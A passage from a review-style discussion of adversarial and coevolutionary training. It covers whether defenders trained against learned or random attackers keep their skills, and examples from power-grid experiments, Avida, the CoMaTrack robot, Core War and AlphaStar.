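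The experiment says even less about whether finished defenders need a learning opponent. Hill's results cover only two of the combinations that this question requires:

| Defenders | Tested against the learned attacker | Tested against a random attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a learning attacker | 83 steps | Missing |
| Trained with a random attacker | Missing | 216 steps |

An experimenter could fill the gaps by freezing both groups of defenders and swapping their attackers. If the defenders from the first row lasted about 216 steps against a random attacker, they would have kept the basic skill of surviving. If they lasted far less, training against a clever attacker would have left them unprepared for a random one. A low rate of spreading out wouldn't count as failure in this test, because defenders have no reason to use a tactic they no longer need.

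### Conditions that go with lasting skills

In the power-grid experiments, the program's goal doesn't depend on its opponent. The attacker makes the goal harder to reach but provides nothing the program could come to rely on, unlike the rival in the invented arena, which digs up items. Similarly, Avida hosts can keep their skills after they are cured of parasites because their logic functions still earn them resources.

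*CoMaTrack* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another example. A four-legged robot learns in simulation to follow a person while a second robot, which is also learning, competes for the same position and gets in the way. On a standard benchmark without an active rival, the trained system scored 92.1 per cent at following a single target. It has 3 billion parameters and did better than earlier systems with 7 billion. But those systems learned by imitating demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than from the rival.

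An agent with a goal of its own can still develop some kinds of dependence. The language-model agents described earlier had household tasks to complete, but they came to rely on a skill bank that helped with those tasks. An agent with its own goal can also fail against a new opponent. The humanoid runner reached the finish line easily when the blocker was limp, but fell over when the blocker was adversarial.

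The evidence on varied opponents is mixed. Training against a growing list of predecessors was associated with general skill in Core War, and league training improved AlphaStar's results against strategies held back from its training. But the archive of champions failed in the predator and prey experiments. On the power grid, training against a single attacker that had learned where to strike helped the program far more than training against attackers that made cuts at random. Random cuts are varied, but they seldom create the situations a program most needs to practise. Choosing opponents that were both different and strong gave Simione and Nolfi's full method only a modest advantage over the simplified version.

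Testing agents against opponents held back from training has the clearest support as a way to produce lasting skills, provided that the results affect which agents survive. Simione and Nolfi's robots improved for tens of thousands of generations when selection depended partly on their performance against held-back opponents. Testing only at the end of training can reveal overfitting, but it cannot influence what the agents learned.

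The strongest result on removing the opponent comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained a program against an attacker that stayed fixed. They left for future work alternating training, in which the attacker and the program take turns learning. If both sides adapted, the program might keep improving at its task when no attacker is present, or the two might learn habits that work only against each other, as Pink and Green may have done in Territory Paint Wars. Testing the program without an attacker after every few turns would show which was happening.
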